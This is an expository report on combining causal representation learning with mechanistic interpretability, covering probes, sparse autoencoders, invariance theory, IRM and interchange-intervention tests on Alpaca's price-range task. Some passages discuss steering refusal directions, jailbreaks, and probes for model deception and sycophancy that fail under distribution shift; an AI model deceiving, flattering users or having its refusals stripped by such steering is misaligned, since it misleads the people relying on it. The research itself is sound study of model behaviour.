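# Causal representation learning and mechanistic interpretability for robust language model behaviour

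## What are the two fields, and why combine them?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computation inside a trained neural network. Researchers change parts of the network's internal activity and record the effect on its output. Causal representation learning (CRL) is the branch of machine learning that studies when a learner can recover the hidden variables behind its data, such as the positions of objects in a photograph from its pixels alone. The two fields grew up separately, but several research groups now combine them, mostly in the hope of predicting and controlling how large language models behave on inputs unlike any they were tested on.

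### From text to activations

A language model begins by splitting text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looking up a list of numbers for each one. Most models in this literature are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer as a stack of layers, each of which adds to a running total. Each token position has its own running total, called the residual stream.

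A layer makes two additions. First come the attention heads, which carry information between positions. Each head computes a weight for the current token and every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of their vectors, and adds a transformed version of the sum to the stream. Then a feed-forward block works on each position by itself: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every number in the result (the outputs are the network's neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. For position $i$ at layer $l$:

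$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final position's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws the next token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

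An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer and one position while processing an input. Each component adds its output to the activations, so an early attention head can directly affect any later component. The network can therefore be described as a graph whose nodes are its components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph responsible for a given behaviour.

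In this report, a concept is a property that a person could name and imagine changing, such as the sentiment of a review. A feature is a direction or subspace of activation space where someone has proposed that the model represents something. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, rightly distinguishes features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses, from neurons and heads, which are parts of the architecture.

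Researchers test and exploit such hypotheses with a few standard tools. One is the probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that takes activations as input. To build a probe for harmful requests, a researcher collects labelled prompts, records each prompt's activation at some layer, and fits the classifier to predict the label. High accuracy shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Jin and Harrasse stress this limitation in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, noting that activations have so many dimensions that a linear classifier can often separate even random labels.

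The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a response to a different difficulty. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because a network represents more features than it has dimensions, an idea that goes by the name of superposition. An SAE is a second network that rewrites each activation $a$ as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder $\phi$ produces a long list of mostly zeros, its decoder $\psi$ rebuilds the activation from that list, and training minimises

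$$\|a-\psi(\phi(a))\|^2+\lambda\|\phi(a)\|_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries. Each dictionary entry is a candidate feature, although quite different dictionaries can score about equally well.

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations at run time to change its behaviour. The simplest way to compute one is to subtract one average activation from another. In one experiment from Jin and Harrasse's lecture, the researchers averaged activations over questions that call for reasoning and subtracted the average over questions that call for recall. They then added or removed the resulting direction to strengthen or weaken the model's reasoning.

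### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) write the rule as $X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$, where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ is the direct causes of $X_i$ and $U_i$ is unexplained noise. The sign $:=$ marks a one-way assignment from the right side to the left.

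Their example with storks needs three variables. Across Europe, the number of storks $S$ is a reasonable predictor of the human birth rate $B$. Suppose that economic development $E$ drives both:

$$E := U_E, \qquad S := f_S(E, U_S), \qquad B := f_B(E, U_B)$$

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the rules for the other variables unchanged. If somebody releases storks until $S = s$, written $do(S := s)$, the constant $s$ replaces the rule for $S$. This removes the link from $E$ to $S$, and the birth rate does not change. If storks did bring babies, the same release would raise the birth rate. Without further assumptions, we cannot tell from records of storks and births alone which explanation is correct, because both can produce the same correlation.

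A neural network fits this definition unusually well. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat each activation as a variable and the arithmetic that produces it as its rule, with no noise term. Overwriting an activation is then an intervention in the textbook sense. Adding a steering vector is slightly different because it shifts the old value, and Geiger and colleagues widen the definition of an intervention to cover operations that transform a rule instead of replacing it.

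### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to interpretability, using a model's refusal of a request as the running example.

At the level of association, we ask whether some activation $h$ is associated with refusal $y$, that is, whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. A probe can answer this, but it can't determine whether the layer in question computes the refusal, because an earlier layer may encode something else that drives both the activation and the refusal. A related problem is that a classifier can perform well by relying on how a request sounds. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests did better than keyword matching on prompts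 designed to defeat keyword matching, but on an independent set of prompts they flagged 29% to 42% of the benign ones that merely sounded harmful.

At the level of intervention, we test whether changing the activation changes refusal by comparing $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with the ordinary rate $p(y)$. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports such a test on eight models, with a separate direction for each. Adding the direction to unaltered prompts, at one and a half times the model's own average shift, raised the refusal measure by 0.04 to 0.39. Subtracting it from prompts whose inserted text had made refusal more common undid between 41% and 92% of the rise. The result is persuasive because random directions of the same length moved refusal by at most 0.02, and they still had less effect after the experimenters scaled them up to disturb harmless prompts equally. Such a result supports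 a claim about the tested conditions, but Joshi and colleagues point out that it would not make the direction *the* refusal mechanism, nor guarantee that the effect holds for a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse).

A counterfactual question concerns a single case, such as what change to the activation would have produced a refusal on a prompt $x_0$ where a jailbreak succeeded. Joshi and colleagues write the imagined output as $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0)$ and consider claims at this level largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. However, anyone with access to the model can find out what a particular overwrite would have done by rerunning the same prompt with the activation changed and the random seed fixed. It is harder to answer a question about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it had represented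 the request as harmful, with everything else the same. One edit to an activation may alter several concepts together, and somebody has to specify which of them stay fixed.

Evidence at one level does not support claims at the next. Joshi and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which Elazar and colleagues removed one linguistic property at a time from the activations of BERT, an older language model, and measured how much its word predictions worsened. A probe's accuracy at detecting a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on that property. Such overreach is common. In a pilot audit of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence supports.

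### What each field has, and what it lacks

Geiger and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers can measure and set every number in a neural network exactly, whereas weather, brains and economies are hard to manipulate precisely. In a sense, the low-level causal account of a network is already complete, but it consists of weights and vectors that nobody can read.

In the course slides *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Geiger traces the causal strand of the field to papers from 2018 and 2019 that controlled networks by manipulating neurons. In 2020, Vig and colleagues brought in mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, and the first circuits papers appeared. Work on sparse autoencoders for language models followed in 2023. Geiger also notes that "mechanistic" has at least four current meanings,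 some of which describe a research community more than a method. This report uses the narrow technical meaning, which is understanding networks through their causal mechanisms.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers have not agreed on which variables to use in their explanations. Circuit researchers commonly take attention heads and feed-forward blocks as their nodes, but others use SAE features, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues for plain neurons. The choice determines what can count as an explanation. Geiger's slides use two-digit addition to show what a good explanation might look like. A person explaining 17 + 25 would name a variable for the carried 1, and a causal explanation of a model that adds should identify something inside the model that plays the same role. Researchers check this with interchange interventions, which copy part of an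 activation from the model's run on one input into its run on another. They have to propose the carry as a variable before they can test for it.

Most research on causality takes the variables as given, Schölkopf and colleagues remark, as when a medical dataset has columns for dose and outcome. CRL is for data such as images, where we observe pixels and have to learn the causal variables from them. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) models $d$ observed variables $X$ as $X = g(S)$, where $S$ stands for a much smaller number $n$ of hidden variables and the mixing function $g$ is unknown. The aim is to invert $g$ and learn how the hidden variables cause one another.

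The problem goes back to independent component analysis, a 1990s technique for unmixing signals. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved that, without extra structure, nobody can recover the hidden variables from the observations alone. Much of CRL is therefore a search for extra structure that suffices. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence and the stated assumptions determine it up to some harmless ambiguity, such as the order in which the variables are listed. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) is a typical CRL paper. It proves that pairs of observations, taken before and after a random unknown intervention, identify the hidden variables under mild assumptions, and it tests the method on simple images, including images of a simulated robot arm.

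CRL methods have a poor record outside such settings. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built an optical experiment with known control inputs and tested whether representative CRL methods could recover them. None did so consistently, and most failed even on a simpler synthetic version of the data. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *CausalVerse*, complain that evaluations tend to use either simplistic synthetic data or real tasks whose true variables are unknown. The benchmark they built to address this, with about 200,000 images and 3 million video frames, is also simulated.

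The proposal to combine the fields treats a language model's activations as the observations $X$ and concepts as the hidden variables. *Understanding Language Models 1* (Song, 2026) points out that interpretability researchers know the computational graph and search for the mechanism within it, while in CRL the variables themselves are unknown. Theorems from CRL could specify what evidence would identify a feature, and interpretability offers a system on which to run the experiments. However, methods that struggle with a small optical experiment may not cope with a language model, where no list of true concepts exists to check the answers against.

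Many researchers work in both fields. Stanford is the main source of causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple causal model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a network. Geiger, who took a doctorate there in 2023, leads the Pr(Ai)²R Group. Mila's Dhanya Sridhar, an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal, works with Shruti Joshi on identifiable concepts, including a sparse autoencoder variant with a uniqueness proof. Kun Zhang, a philosophy professor at Carnegie Mellon University with an affiliation in machine learning, co-leads the CMU CLeaR-Aether Group, where Xiangchen Song has extended temporal CRL, which recovers hidden variables from sequences, to language models. Bernhard Schölkopf, whose 2021 paper set out the CRL programme, works at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, as do Wieland Brendel and Patrik Reizinger, who wrote *Position*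 with Joshi and Sridhar. Aaron Mueller, who also co-wrote *Position*, is an assistant professor at Boston University and has led work on benchmarks and on whether steering one concept disturbs others.

### The problem they want to solve

Interpretability tools often fail under distribution shift, when the inputs they are later used on differ from those researchers fitted or tested them on. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) starts from the observation that probes for deception and sycophancy can fail under such a shift. Joshi and colleagues collect similar cases: circuits that are brittle on new data, steering vectors that are badly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs, and edits to a model's stored facts that revert when the user paraphrases the question.

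The failures are not uniform, which makes them harder to plan for. In *Linear Probes Transfer*, a harmful-request probe from the base model still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well in two kinds of successor model, even though the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. However, a decision threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. Without a theory of what the probe detects, it would have been hard to predict which change would cause a failure.

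Causal knowledge might make a model's behaviour more predictable or more robust, and these two benefits are easily confused. Suppose a model refuses requests because they contain alarming words. A researcher who has found that mechanism can forecast a refusal when a user asks how to kill a frozen computer program, but the model will still refuse. Getting it to answer takes a further step, such as retraining or steering, which can go wrong even if the diagnosis is right. Joshi and colleagues argue mostly for predictability. They say that a causal account can characterise which shifts are likely to cause failure, but concede that testing such forecasts in advance remains future work.

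The two fields also use the word "causal" differently. Schölkopf and colleagues meant causes in the world, and argued that a learner that captures how the world generates its data should cope better when conditions change. Interpretability researchers study causes inside the network. A network can have an orderly mechanism for following a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data without determining it. A researcher who fully understands that mechanism can predict where the model will fail, but this understanding doesn't make the model more robust.

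## Why should knowing causes help on unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers hope that causal knowledge will make models robust because most systems consist of separate mechanisms, and a change in circumstances usually alters only a few of them. A predictor that relies on the mechanism producing its target should therefore keep working as long as that mechanism stays the same. This argument is sound given its assumptions, but most of the dispute in the past few years has been about whether real data and learning methods satisfy them.

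### The invariance argument

Schölkopf and colleagues base the argument on what they call the principle of independent causal mechanisms. They write the joint distribution of a set of variables as a product with one factor per variable:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_i P(X_i\mid \mathrm{PA}_i)$$

Each factor is a mechanism, which gives the distribution of one variable for every setting of its direct causes. Under the principle, changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and knowing one gives no information about another. For example, the distribution of temperature at a given altitude depends on physics and should be much the same in two neighbouring countries. The distribution of altitudes in a dataset depends on where people built weather stations, so moving the stations changes only that distribution. But a model that predicts altitude from temperature combines both factors, so moving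 the stations can make it less accurate. Schölkopf and colleagues also hypothesise that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few of the causal factors.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this into a precise statement about prediction. Let $e$ stand for an environment, such as a hospital or a year, and let $S^*$ be the set of direct causes of a target $Y$. Suppose that in every environment

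$$Y^e = g(X^e_{S^*}, \varepsilon^e)$$

with the same function $g$, the same noise distribution, and noise independent of the causes. Then the distribution of $Y$ given those causes is identical everywhere, however much the causes themselves shift. The conditions are demanding. The set has to include all the direct causes, and the change of environment must not act on $Y$ itself. Leaving out one direct cause, or substituting an indirect one, can destroy the invariance. A hidden variable that affects both the features and the target can destroy it too.

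Peters and colleagues used the property in reverse to discover causes. Their method tests which subsets of features predict $Y$ in the same way across environments, and keeps only the features common to every subset that passes. If the environments are all alike, many subsets pass and the method can't single out the causes.

Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee is about the worst case. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, restate it for a predictor $f_\theta$ with loss $\ell$:

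$$\theta_{\text{causal}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}^{(do)}} \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(Y,f_\theta(X))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}^{(do)}$ contains every distribution that interventions on the features could produce, including very large interventions. The causal predictor has the smallest maximum error over that set. On a mild shift, a predictor that also uses non-causal features may do much better.

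### Carrying an effect to a new population

Transportability is the corresponding theory for the effects of interventions. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, define it as a licence to transfer an effect measured in experiments to a population that researchers can only observe.

Suppose that a trial finds that a drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points among younger patients and by 30 among older ones. Half the trial's patients were older, so the average effect was 20 points. In a second city, 80% of patients are older. If the cities differ only in age, the effect there should be $0.2\times10+0.8\times30=26$ points. In general, with $z$ for age and a star for the new population:

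$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z)$$

This formula is correct only if the populations differ in the way we assumed. Pearl and Bareinboim record such assumptions in a selection diagram, a causal graph with extra nodes that point to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) contrasts the age example with a case where the populations have the same age distribution and differ only in how a measured trait depends on age. Nobody has measured age itself in this case. The original effect carries over unchanged, so reweighting by the trait would introduce an error. The data on the trait could look the same in both cases, so the researcher needs outside knowledge to choose the formula.

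Joshi and colleagues propose using transportability to work out when an interpretability result will hold elsewhere. For example, if a steering vector's effect varies with the language of the prompt, and new users write more often in Polish, a researcher can reweight the measured effects to match the new mix of languages, but only if someone has measured the effect on Polish prompts.

### Must a robust agent have learned causes?

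These results show when causal knowledge is enough for an agent to cope with new conditions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked whether it is also necessary.

Richens and Everitt study an agent that observes part of an environment, makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on both the decision and the environment. The shifts are local interventions, each of which applies a function to one variable regardless of the others, such as fixing its value or adding a constant. The agent also faces random mixtures of these, and it knows which shift has occurred. The two main assumptions are that the decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine utility, as a doctor's diagnosis does not change the patient's disease, and that the best policy differs between some environments, so adapting is not trivial.

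Under these assumptions, for almost all environments, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of every variable that influences utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of an outcome but never its average. A second theorem covers imperfect agents. If the agent always comes within $\delta$ of the best achievable expected utility, its policies determine an approximate model $P'$ with

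$$|P'(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)-P(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)|\le\gamma(\delta)$$

where $\gamma(0)=0$ and $\gamma$ grows linearly while $\delta$ is small. Weak causal links may drop out of the reconstructed graph. A third theorem gives the converse: anyone with an approximately correct causal model can find policies that are approximately optimal after a shift.

The proof uses the agent's decisions to work out the unknown probabilities. When two interventions are mixed in varying proportions, the agent's best decision changes at some proportion. That proportion gives an equation in the unknown probabilities, and enough such equations determine them all.

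The theorem applies to agents that do well under every local shift in every relevant variable. Language models have not met that standard, so the theorem doesn't show that a capable one must contain a causal model of the world. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to have learned some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a robust agent. An agent can't learn the causal structure from training data that don't determine it.

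The theorem also does not show where in a network to look for a causal model. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that somebody could compute the model from the agent's decisions across many shifts. The activations need not contain a separate variable for each cause. Finally, a chatbot's replies change what its user does next, which violates the assumption about decisions. This gap may matter least, because Richens and Everitt used the assumption mainly to simplify the proof, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that covers tasks that violate it.

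### A perfect explanation of a failing model

An explanation by itself adds little robustness, as an invented example shows. A company trains a model to sort emails into complaints and other messages, with equal numbers of each. The real cue is whether the text describes a problem with a product, which gives the right answer 80% of the time in every setting. The shortcut is a reference code that the company's web form adds mostly to complaints, which gives the right answer 95% of the time in the training data. After the company redesigns the form, the code appears mostly on other messages and is right only 10% of the time.

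Suppose the two cues err independently. When they disagree in training, the shortcut is right with probability $0.95\times0.20/(0.95\times0.20+0.05\times0.80)$, or about 83%. The most accurate policy on the training data is therefore to follow the code and ignore the text.

| What the model follows | Accuracy in training | After a mild shift (code right 85% of the time) | After the redesign (code right 10% of the time) |
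|---|---|---|---|
| The real cue | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The code | 95% | 85% | 10% |
| The opposite of the code | 5% | 15% | 90% |

Suppose a researcher has perfect causal knowledge of the model that follows the code. Changing the code while keeping the text fixed always changes the answer, and changing the text while keeping the code fixed never does. When the researcher overwrites the activation that carries the code, the answer changes to match. The researcher can therefore predict that the model's accuracy on any new batch of emails will equal the share of emails in that batch whose code is correct. After the redesign, the researcher correctly predicts 10% accuracy, but the model still misfiles 90 of every 100 emails. The prediction also depends on how often the code is correct in the new emails, which the researcher can't learn by studying the model's internals.

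In the world, a problem with a product causes a complaint and the code is a by-product of the form, but the code causes the model's answer. The invariance argument applies only to causes in the world.

A version of the argument does apply inside the network. The weights stay the same when the inputs change, so the rule that maps inputs to answers is invariant. This is a good reason to expect causal knowledge of a model to help forecast its errors, and researchers have begun to test this. But an invariant rule can still be less accurate on unfamiliar inputs. Real explanations are also less complete than the one in the example. Researchers check them on particular inputs, and the model may use other components on unfamiliar ones.

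The table also shows why a causal predictor may do worse than a shortcut. The real cue is more accurate only when the code's reliability falls below 80%, so the shortcut is still the better choice after the mild shift. If the company labels a few emails after the redesign, it can learn to reverse the code and reach 90% accuracy, 10 points higher than with the real cue.

### Do causal predictors win in practice?

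Nastl and Hardt tested the argument on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, in areas such as health, employment and voting. Each dataset had natural domains, so they could train in some and test in another. For each task, they used published research to pick a conservative set of causal features and a larger set of "arguably causal" ones. In the diabetes task, where the domains were racial groups, the conservative set had 4 of the 25 features, including education and former smoking. The larger set had 17 and added features such as obesity, which may be both a cause and a result of diabetes. They trained about 42,000 models on the conservative set, the larger set or all the features.

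In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the best accuracy, within error bars, in both the training domains and the new one. Their accuracy also dropped less between domains than that of the causal models, significantly so in 7 tasks. Adding features that the target causes, such as hypertension when predicting diabetes, improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had them. Training another 468,000 models to check whether misclassified features could explain the results did not change the conclusion.

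This is strong evidence against simply finding the causes and discarding the other features, but weaker evidence against the theory, as Nastl and Hardt acknowledge. In two hospital tasks, the conservative set had only 5 of 7,491 features, which can hardly be all the direct causes of a patient's death or length of stay. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the most common answer.

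Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked at the three tasks with the largest gaps and found that many of the "causal" features were the ones whose relation to the target changed most between domains. In the income task these included race and place of birth. Many non-causal features barely changed. They also ran a simulation in which the target depends on one causal feature $x$ and several others $\mathbf{r}$:

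$$y=ax+s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r}+\text{noise}$$

The model with all features performed better when $s=1$ in both training and testing. When $s$ changed to $-1$ for the test, the causal model performed better. The simulation was bound to come out this way, but it shows that the benchmarks lacked a reversal of this kind. The reply explains the benchmark result better than it supports using only causal features, because a practitioner can't check in advance which features will be stable in an unseen domain.

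Hidden variables may explain why the causal features were unstable. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) shows that if an unobserved variable influences both the features and the target, and its distribution differs between environments, a good predictor has to learn relationships specific to each environment. Non-causal features help because they carry information about the hidden variable. The paper also reports that gradient-boosted trees reached 69.9% accuracy in new domains with the conservative causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. Nearly all the gain came from adding the arguably causal features, as we would expect if the conservative sets had left out real causes.

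Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks do not include the kind of shift under which shortcuts do harm. In these benchmarks, models that do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data. In the email example, by contrast, the more a model relies on the code, the better it does before the redesign and the worse it does after.

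Testing models on a benchmark where shortcuts fail risks circularity, because such a benchmark will favour models that avoid shortcuts. The practical value of avoiding them depends on how often inputs shift in ways that make them fail. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found subsets of standard test sets, sometimes more than half the examples, on which models with higher accuracy in training conditions did worse. Their method searches for such subsets, so it shows that they exist and can be large, but not how often a user would encounter one.

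In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) give a precise condition for when causal knowledge helps. They consider linear regression with plentiful data from an old setting, $n_Q$ labelled examples from a new one, and a list $\mathcal{I}$ of feature sets that might be invariant. The condition depends on the margin $\Delta$, the difference in error between the best candidate and its rivals in the new setting. If $\Delta$ is larger than roughly $\log|\mathcal{I}|/n_Q$, and the old data allow accurate estimates, their procedure can match the best candidate. In favourable cases, this reduces the number of new examples needed for an error within $\epsilon$ of the optimum from order $d/\epsilon$ to order $d$, where $d$ is the number of features. If the margin is smaller, no algorithm can reliably exploit the list.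 Large shifts between settings tend to create large margins, so causal knowledge helps most when conditions have changed a lot.

### Learning invariance from data

Choosing causal features by hand is impossible when the input is an image or a paragraph. In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which tries to learn a suitable representation from several training environments. Ordinary training pools the environments and minimises the total error. IRM also requires a single classifier $w$, applied to the representation $\varphi$, to be the best possible one in every environment.

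$$\min_{\varphi,\,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\varphi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R^e(w'\circ\varphi)\ \text{for all } e$$

where $R^e$ is the error in environment $e$. Suppose the company in the email example has two branches, and the code is right 95% of the time in one and 85% in the other. A classifier that uses the code should be 95% confident in the first branch and 85% in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. The real cue calls for 80% confidence in each, and passes. If the code were equally reliable in both branches, IRM would have no grounds to reject it.

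Invariant risk minimization has mostly disappointed. The full problem is hard to solve, so people use approximations. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) proves that the practical linear version can miss the right invariance even in very simple problems. It can then generalise worse than ordinary training, and it is extremely sensitive to sampling. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) gives one reason for this failure. The relaxed conditions admit extra predictors that are not invariant in the original sense, and the method selects them whenever they fit the training data better. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that a nonlinear classifier can come extremely close to satisfying the objective while relying on shortcuts for most test inputs, and can do worse than chance when conditions change enough.

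Experiments support the same conclusion. In Reddy and colleagues' comparison, an ordinary neural network reached 80.9% accuracy in new domains, while IRM reached 65.5%. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that special methods brought significant gains only when the experimenters planted an extreme shortcut and then reversed it. In that test, ordinary training did worse than chance. The special methods did better, but still much worse than a model that ignored the shortcut would have. All this is evidence against IRM as a way of finding an invariant predictor, but it does not show that such a predictor would fail once found.

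### The right variables without the right rule

Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, tested what happens when a network finds the right hidden variables. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. In their simplest task, every example in a prompt follows $y=z^{\top}x$ with the same hidden weights $z$, and the model has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. It could infer $z$ and apply the rule, or take a shortcut and guess from the examples whose $x$ is most similar to the new one.

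To block the shortcut, Mittal and colleagues built a transformer in two parts. One part compresses the examples into a short vector, and the other predicts the answer using only that vector and the new $x$. They compared it with a standard transformer of equal size on tasks including regression, classification, visual puzzles and real gene-knockout data. To test unfamiliar inputs, they drew $x$ from a distribution three times as wide or used new combinations of familiar hidden factors.

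The redesigned model had no significant advantage. In the synthetic regression tasks, both kinds of model did much worse on unfamiliar inputs, though the standard model's performance dropped slightly less. Yet in most tasks a linear probe could recover the true hidden variables from the compressed vector. When the experimenters replaced the second part of the model with the true rule, such as the dot product $z^{\top}x$, the model did much better on unfamiliar inputs and solved most of the tasks. The main exception was nonlinear regression, where the hidden variables were probably too hard to infer.

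The bottleneck did make the models easier to understand and control, but it left robustness unchanged. Mittal and colleagues could edit the compressed vector and get the correct answer for the edited task, which they could not do with the standard transformer. These were small models trained from scratch on artificial or narrow tasks, and a large language model may behave differently.

This result is compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem. A causal model consists of variables and the rules that connect them. The redesigned transformer had learned the variables, but only an approximation to the rule that worked well enough on the range of inputs it had seen. Even the correct causal graph may add little. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), a model with the graph and a model without it had the same error on unfamiliar inputs when both could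 observe the whole environment and had comparable training data. The graph helped when the models could observe only part of the environment, because it limited how far errors spread.

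## How is a causal explanation of a language model tested?

Researchers test a causal explanation of a language model by changing a variable inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. This test is based on causal abstraction, a theory for comparing the network with a much smaller causal model of the same task, called the high-level model. The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two always have matching effects.

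In practice the test has four steps:

1. Propose a high-level model that solves the task, with a few intermediate variables between input and output.
2. Match each intermediate variable to a part of the network, such as a subspace of the activation at one layer and token. This match is the alignment.
3. Run the network on a base input and a source input. Then run the base again, with the matched part overwritten by its value from the source run. This is an interchange intervention.
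4. Make the same swap in the high-level model, compare the two outputs, and repeat for many pairs of inputs.

### A worked example with prices

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, ran this test on Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters that follows instructions. Each prompt contained a price range and the price of an item. Alpaca had to answer Yes if the price was within the range and No otherwise. Later work calls the task PriceTag, and Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, write its high-level model as two comparisons joined by "and":

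$$f(X_{lb},X_{ub},X_q)=[X_{lb}<X_q]\wedge[X_q<X_{ub}]$$

Here $X_{lb}$ and $X_{ub}$ are the lower and upper bounds, $X_q$ is the item's price, and the two brackets are the intermediate variables, each either true or false.

Suppose we want to test the claim that some subspace holds the result of the upper-bound comparison. We could use these two inputs, with prices in dollars:

| | Range | Item's price | Above the lower bound? | Below the upper bound? | Answer |
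|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.00 to 6.00 | 7.50 | true | false | No |
| Source | 1.00 to 5.00 | 0.50 | false | true | No |
| Base with the source's upper-bound result | 2.00 to 6.00 | 7.50 | true | true | Yes |

After the swap, the high-level model predicts Yes, which is the wrong answer to the base question and one that neither prompt produces by itself. If the subspace held Alpaca's final answer, the swap would copy one No over another and the output would stay the same. A change to Yes is therefore fairly specific evidence that the subspace holds the comparison.

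The same pair can distinguish between rival explanations. Alpaca might instead compute the midpoint of the range and check whether the item's price is close enough to it. Swapping in the source's midpoint, 3.00, would leave the price 4.50 away, more than half the width of the base range, so the prediction is No. Or Alpaca might store the whole range as one variable. Swapping in the source's range would still leave the item's price of 7.50 outside it, so the prediction is again No.

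Wu and colleagues tested both of these rival models, along with a causal model that has both comparisons as variables and one that has only the lower-bound comparison. For each, they searched seven layers and a series of token positions for the best alignment. Swaps gave the predicted answer 90% of the time for the lower-bound model, 86% for the model with both comparisons, 72% for the whole-range model and 70% for the midpoint model. Alpaca itself answered 85% of the ordinary prompts correctly.

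The search also showed roughly where the computation happens. The comparison results were clearest around layer 10, one or two tokens after the item's price. Later layers seemed to copy them to the last token of the prompt, from which Alpaca produces its answer.

### How to find the subspace

Nobody could find such a subspace by inspection, since each of Alpaca's activations has 4,096 dimensions and a variable may be spread over many of them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the subspace from examples. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, a matrix $Q$ has rows of length one at right angles to each other, and these rows span the subspace. If $r_{\text{base}}$ and $r_{\text{src}}$ are the activations on the two inputs, the network continues its base run with

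$$r_{\text{inv}}=(I-Q^{\top}Q)\,r_{\text{base}}+Q^{\top}Q\,r_{\text{src}}$$

The matrix $Q^{\top}Q$ keeps the part of an activation inside the subspace, and $I-Q^{\top}Q$ keeps the rest. The update therefore combines the part of the source activation inside the subspace with the part of the base activation outside it.

For example, suppose the activations have only two dimensions, with $r_{\text{base}}=(3,1)$ and $r_{\text{src}}=(1,5)$, and the subspace is the single direction $(0.6,0.8)$. The base's value along this direction is $0.6\times3+0.8\times1=2.6$, and the source's is $4.6$. Adding the difference of 2 to the base along this direction gives $r_{\text{inv}}=(3,1)+2\times(0.6,0.8)=(4.2,2.6)$. Both coordinates have changed, but the value along the perpendicular direction $(-0.8,0.6)$ is still $-1.8$.

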